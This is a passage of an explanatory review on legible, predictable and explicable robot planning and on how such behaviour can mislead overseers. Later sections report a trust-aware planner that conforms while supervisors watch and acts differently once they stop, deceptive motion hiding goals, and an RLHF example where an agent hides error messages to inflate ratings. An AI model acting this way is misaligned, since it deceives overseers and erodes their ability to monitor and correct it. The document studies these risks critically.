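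They then redefined the three measures. Explicability is the total probability of all the models except the unknown one. Legibility is the probability of the models that have the robot's true goal. Predictability is the probability that the observer gives, across all the models, to what the robot will do next. The models with the true goal are only some of the known models, so a plan's legibility can't be higher than its explicability, and an inexplicable plan is also illegible. But under Dragan's 2013 formula, a bizarre detour could be highly legible.

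The new definitions also support Kulkarni's view of predictability. If the observer has only one known model and considers plans exponentially less likely as their cost C increases, the explicability of a complete plan rises and falls with exp(−βC). This is Dragan's predictability score, apart from the scaling factor β.

The earlier two-goal example, with the true goal at (3,4) and the other at (−3,4), shows what the unknown model changes. Suppose that the observer initially gives each goal a probability of 0.45 and the unknown model 0.1. The weight for each goal is still exp(−detour), and the unknown model has a constant weight of 0.2. These values are only illustrative. After one step straight towards the true goal, the weights of the two goals are 1 and 0.44, so the probability of the true goal is

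0.45 × 1 / (0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

The same calculation for sideways moves gives:

| Robot's position | True goal, without the unknown model | True goal, with the unknown model | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), straight start | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| (2, 0) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A small sidestep still makes the goal clearer, but a large one now makes it less clear. At (4,0), the observer thinks the robot is about as likely to be doing something unknown as to be pursuing the true goal. Dragan and Srinivasa had to cap the motion's cost to prevent such exaggeration, but here the observer's doubt limits it. The designer still has to estimate how readily people doubt the robot, because the best sidestep depends on the prior and weight of the unknown model.

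Sreedharan and colleagues tested this prediction on Mechanical Turk with pictures of an office robot. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail, or doing some other task, and that it could not move backwards. One group saw a roundabout path that left the robot unable to reach the mail. By the older definition of legibility, that path is strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of 30 people said the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. Another group saw an explicable path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 correctly named coffee as the goal.

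The difference is very large, but the set-up encouraged people to answer "neither". The researchers had mentioned other tasks and added a plant and a bin to the pictures because real rooms are cluttered too. Still, their result agrees with Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier experiment, where people who saw a wildly exaggerated path also tended to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

In a separate test, 22 people rated how surprising they found the same kind of detour on two maps. They found it slightly more surprising on the map that offered the robot more good routes, at 8.2 out of 10 compared with 7.6 (p = .04). Kulkarni's distances can't capture this effect because they measure only how far a plan is from the closest expected one, not how many better plans were available.

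### Putting the measures in one planner

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) turns these definitions into a single planning problem. The planner minimises an objective function that depends on what the observer believes after each step, and the designer sets each step's weight. For explicability as Kulkarni measured it, only the observer's belief at the end of the plan counts. For Dragan's legibility, early steps count more than later ones, and for t-predictability, only step t counts.

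Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended this kind of planning to actions with uncertain results and to observers who can't see everything. A robot that is sometimes out of sight might, for instance, choose a path where people can see it. The designer selects a measure by changing what the observer is trying to infer and what the robot gets rewarded for:

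- For legibility, the observer infers the goal, and the robot loses reward the further their belief is from certainty about the true one.
- For explicability, the robot loses reward in proportion to the observer's belief that it is behaving at random, an idea taken from the 2020 paper.
- For predictability, the observer bets on the next action or state, and the robot loses reward in proportion to the chance that the bet is wrong.

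In these versions, Lepers and colleagues assume for simplicity that the observer knows what the robot's actions do. Kulkarni's planner was meant for observers who may be wrong about that.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), which also seems to describe older work, gives the observer's model the same structure as the robot's but allows different probabilities. The planner then measures the distance between the two models. Comparing their beliefs about goals gives legibility, and comparing their beliefs about plans gives predictability. The shared structure makes the comparison easy but excludes the kind of observer Zhang and colleagues had in mind, whose model might be nothing like the robot's.

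Not all motion planning research has adopted the broader frameworks. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans paths that are clear or deliberately unclear to several observers. It cites the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues for the differences between the terms, but its planner uses Dragan's definition of legibility and her original model of the observer.

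## Can behaviour that meets expectations mislead overseers or waste performance?

Behaviour that meets expectations can both mislead overseers and waste performance, because an explicable plan fits the observer's model, and that model may be wrong. The robot may then act less efficiently to match the observer's mistake, and an observer who sees the mistake apparently confirmed has less reason to question it. This matters most when the observer is an *overseer*, who can also correct or stop the robot.

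### Confirming a mistaken belief

In their 2019 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues mentioned, as an extreme future use of their method, a robot that deceives people by "conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations". In their Bayesian account of 2020, Sreedharan and colleagues conceded that even ordinary explicable plans can be construed as deceptive, but added that such plans could be called "white lies" because the aim is only to make the interaction easier.

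Their model of an observer, which includes an "unknown" explanation for the robot's behavior, can show what such a lie does. Suppose the observer has one model of the robot, which is wrong, and gives it a probability of 0.9. The other 0.1 is the observer's doubt about whether they understand the robot at all. As in the earlier two-goal example, an expected plan has a weight of 1 under the observer's model, and every plan has a weight of 0.2 under the unknown one. After an expected plan, the doubt falls to

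0.1 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.02.

After a plan whose cost looks three units too high, which has a weight of exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, the observer's doubt rises to about 0.31. The observer was right to have some doubt, but the explicable plan removed most of it.

Sreedharan and colleagues score a behaviour as more deceptive the less probability an observer assigns to the robot's real model after seeing it. That score can't distinguish explicable plans from other behaviour, because an observer who has never considered the real model assigns it zero probability whatever the robot does. A better measure would be how much the behaviour reduces the observer's justified doubt.

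The harm from meeting an observer's expectations depends on what the observer does next. If a robot struggles across a glass floor because its owner expects it to take the short route, the owner may send it that way again carrying a tray of drinks.

Legible behavior can't mislead anyone about the goal in this way, because its definition counts only the probability of the true goal. But it conveys nothing beyond the goal. For example, a legible reach shows which bottle the arm is heading for, but not how likely the arm is to drop it. You also can't tell from the motion alone whether the planner was trying to reveal the true goal or suggest a false one.

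The same mathematics can be used to hide intentions. Dragan and her colleagues also worked on deceptive motion, which leads an observer to infer the wrong goal. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) covers both revealing and hiding intentions when the observer sees only part of what the robot does. A *k-ambiguous* plan hides the true goal among at least k possible ones, and a *j-legible* plan lets the observer narrow the possibilities to j. Other plans reveal or hide the next actions when the observer already knows the goal.

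In the preface to their book, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that trust can be "weaponized", and they leave open whether AI agents should tell even white lies. They also worry that people may mistake a system that is modelling them for a simple tool. An observer who knows that a planner fits its behaviour to their expectations can at least treat a lack of surprises as weak evidence.

### Limiting what the robot gives up

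The mildest remedy is for the robot to choose, from the plans that are optimal in its own model, the one closest to what the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as lying only by omission, because the robot leaves the observer's mistake uncorrected but doesn't sacrifice performance to support it. This helps only when one of the robot's optimal plans is also explicable, which was the case in about half of Kulkarni's car problems and none of the delivery problems.

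A planner can also accept a somewhat worse plan but limit how much worse, so that a large gain in explicability can't outweigh a serious danger. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, give the example of a robot that hands someone a box. The person expects it at a nearby spot, next to a cup. That's fine if the cup is empty, but knocking over a full cup could cause an electric shock, and the person may not have noticed whether it is full.

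Their planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. It chooses the policy π with the highest expected return (total reward) in the observer's model, on the condition that in every state s

V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R(π*, s).

Here V_R is the expected return in the robot's own model, π* is the robot's optimal policy, and the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a robot walks along a cliff to a goal, and the observer wrongly thinks it might slip. The direct route returns 94 and the longest safe detour returns 90, so they suggest a δ of 90/94, or about 0.957. With a suitable δ, the robot keeps some distance from the edge without going all the way round.

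They also tested the method on a real robot that had to put a napkin on a table where a vase of water restricted its arm. The robot's optimal plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, away from the user. With δ = 0.85, it drove round and put the napkin beside the user's plate, as she expected. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first.

Hanni and colleagues write that the bound ensures the robot never chooses an unsafe behavior. This claim is too strong because the bound applies to the average return, so a policy can meet it and still, on rare occasions, end in disaster. In the cliff example, a policy that returned 94 except for a 2% chance of a fall worth −100 would average about 90.1 and pass. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unsafe behavior always shows up as a low return, and they leave other criteria to future work. They did not ask people to rate the resulting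 behavior. *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, a 2025 follow-up by Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, covers robots that are still learning and sets separate limits on safety and performance.

### Correcting the observer or the room

Explaining the difference avoids the lie. If the owner learns that the robot has trouble with glass, the detour no longer looks pointless. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) let a robot balance explaining its plan against conforming to expectations. The planner minimises the length of the explanation plus α times the extra plan cost of conforming. A low α gives more explicable plans, and a high α gives plans that need more explanation. If α equals the number of differences between the robot's model and the human's, explaining every difference adds no more to the total than one unit of extra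 plan cost. The robot then follows its own optimal plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

Explanations take time and attention. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a long one can overload a person in the middle of a critical task, and that some robots can't send one. A rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building, for example, may have too little bandwidth. The shortest explanation also corrects only the errors that make the current plan look wrong, so the owner may learn about the glass floor but still be wrong about the stairs.

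Designers can also change the surroundings, as with the restaurant barriers that make customers expect the robot waiter to take the longer route. The customers are then right about the route, even if they never learn why the robot couldn't pass between the tables. But in a 2020 paper on designing such environments, Kulkarni and colleagues suggested that people are less surprised when they see similar odd behavior again. If so, the barriers help less on each later trip.

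### Earning trust and spending it

A robot gains little from conforming if nobody is watching. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) built a planner around this idea. A human supervisor can watch the robot or do something else, and watches less as trust grows. In the version they tested, an explicable plan, meaning one the supervisor expects, raises trust by one level. The robot's optimal plan looks odd and lowers trust if the supervisor sees it, but raises trust if the supervisor isn't looking and the robot reaches the goal. The planner weighs each plan's immediate efficiency against these later effects. Under most settings, it chose explicable plans at the two lower levels of trust and optimal plans at the two higher ones.

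Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, nearly all students in computing and engineering. In each of ten rounds, participants could watch a robot cross a map and stop it if it seemed to go wrong, or earn extra points by labelling images. They lost points if the robot failed. Depending on the group, the robot used the trust-aware policy, always chose explicable plans, always chose its own optimal plans, or picked between explicable and optimal plans at random.

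After the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the always-optimal one. Trust grew fastest with the always-explicable robot, though the difference from the trust-aware one was not significant (p = .149). Total cost, including the supervisor's time, averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the always-explicable one.

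That twentyfold gap comes almost entirely from one task, in which the expected route cost the robot 500 and the optimal route 19. The expected routes in the other three tasks cost between 8 and 17. Ten rounds at 17, plus three minutes of watching per round, would have totalled only 200. The reported test statistic (t = 9.63) is also too high for the reported spread of costs. That spread gives a value nearer 3, which would still be significant. The cost comparison leaves out the always-optimal robot, so it doesn't show whether earning trust first led to a lower cost than never trying to earn it.

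The experiment does show how trust affects monitoring. Using the other three groups, the researchers estimated that people watched the robot 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. So the trust-aware robot behaves as people expect while they are likely to be watching, and stops once they probably aren't. This does no harm if the robot's own model is correct, because the robot still reaches the goal, and does so more efficiently. But if the model is wrong, the robot has led its supervisor to stop watching when watching would have been useful.

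Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct but acknowledge that it may not be. They suggest making the robot uncertain about its model and adding a large penalty for failing while unwatched, so that the robot doesn't encourage complete trust. They compare this with the off-switch game, which Dragan and her co-authors used in 2017 to analyse whether a robot will let a person switch it off.

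### Do people correct a robot when they should?

Trust may also affect how people judge a robot while watching it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes. If the arm was heading for the wrong place, they could push it towards the right one. Each person supervised 64 attempts by either a competent robot, which would have succeeded at 75% of them without help, or an incompetent one, which would have succeeded at 25%. The robot's motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, and ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations of competence and motion.

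People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 3% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes. People also made unnecessary corrections to 10% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. This doesn't contradict the trust-aware study, because people in that study could look away to earn points, while here their only job was to watch.

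Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to step in. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the effect may also have been small because people waited too long for early clues to help much. When the incompetent robot moved legibly, they didn't correct it until only about 4% of its path was left. Early clues didn't significantly shorten Dragan's tea task either.

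Missed corrections matter because many learning systems treat silence as approval. At the average rates, a person supervising the incompetent robot left about 21 attempts alone, and about five of those (roughly a quarter) were failures, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues instead report 4% and 7%, and advise designers to be more careful about silence when the robot is competent. Those figures don't fit their other results, which support the opposite advice.

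### When people rate what they can't fully see

Mistaken approval does more damage when a system learns directly from it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which is used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers ask people to compare outputs, fit a reward function to their choices, and train the model to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Dragan co-authored, analyses what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system does.

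Let G be the true return of a sequence of events, and G_obs the return that a rater would expect after seeing only part of it. Standard RLHF rewards G_obs. The rater overestimates the return when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Call a policy optimal if it has the highest average G. Compared with an optimal policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the rater and increases the average overestimate. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimate but achieves a lower true return. Lang and colleagues proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that maximizes average G_obs but isn't optimal must show at least one of these, compared with an optimal policy that doesn't maximize average G_obs.

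In their example of deceptive inflation, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, with made-up values, that installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6. The true average is then 2.5 if the agent installs openly and 2 if it hides errors.

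When an error is hidden, though, the rater sees an empty log. Suppose they think it's equally likely that an installation failed and that the agent never tried, and that never trying is worth 0. They value the empty log at −3, so hiding errors appears to average 3.5 and scores highest. Installing openly looks better only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above about 83%.

Too much suspicion from a rater causes overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message. A rater who assumes that silence means the agent did nothing will reward the agent for producing a long log, even though the user would rather not read one.

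"Deceptive" here means that training systematically favors behavior that gives people false beliefs, and doesn't imply that the system intends anything. These examples are tiny and the raters are simulated, but Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that similar behavior emerges in language models.

Lang and colleagues don't discuss explicable planning, so the connection is only an analogy. In both cases, a system gets credit for how its behavior looks to someone whose understanding is wrong or incomplete. But Kulkarni's robot also has its own model with its own costs, which Hanni and colleagues can use to limit how far it goes to meet expectations. In standard RLHF, the reward comes entirely from the ratings, so there is no separate measure for setting such a limit.

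One possible fix is to model what the rater sees and believes. In four small tests, this led to the best policy three times, once by luck, while standard RLHF never found it. The method requires knowing the rater's beliefs, much as Kulkarni's planner requires the observer's model. Even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough, because if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, ratings cannot show how much the rater would mind the hiding. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything, or letting raters question the system about what it did. The second idea requires the system to answer accurately, which they describe as an unsolved problem.
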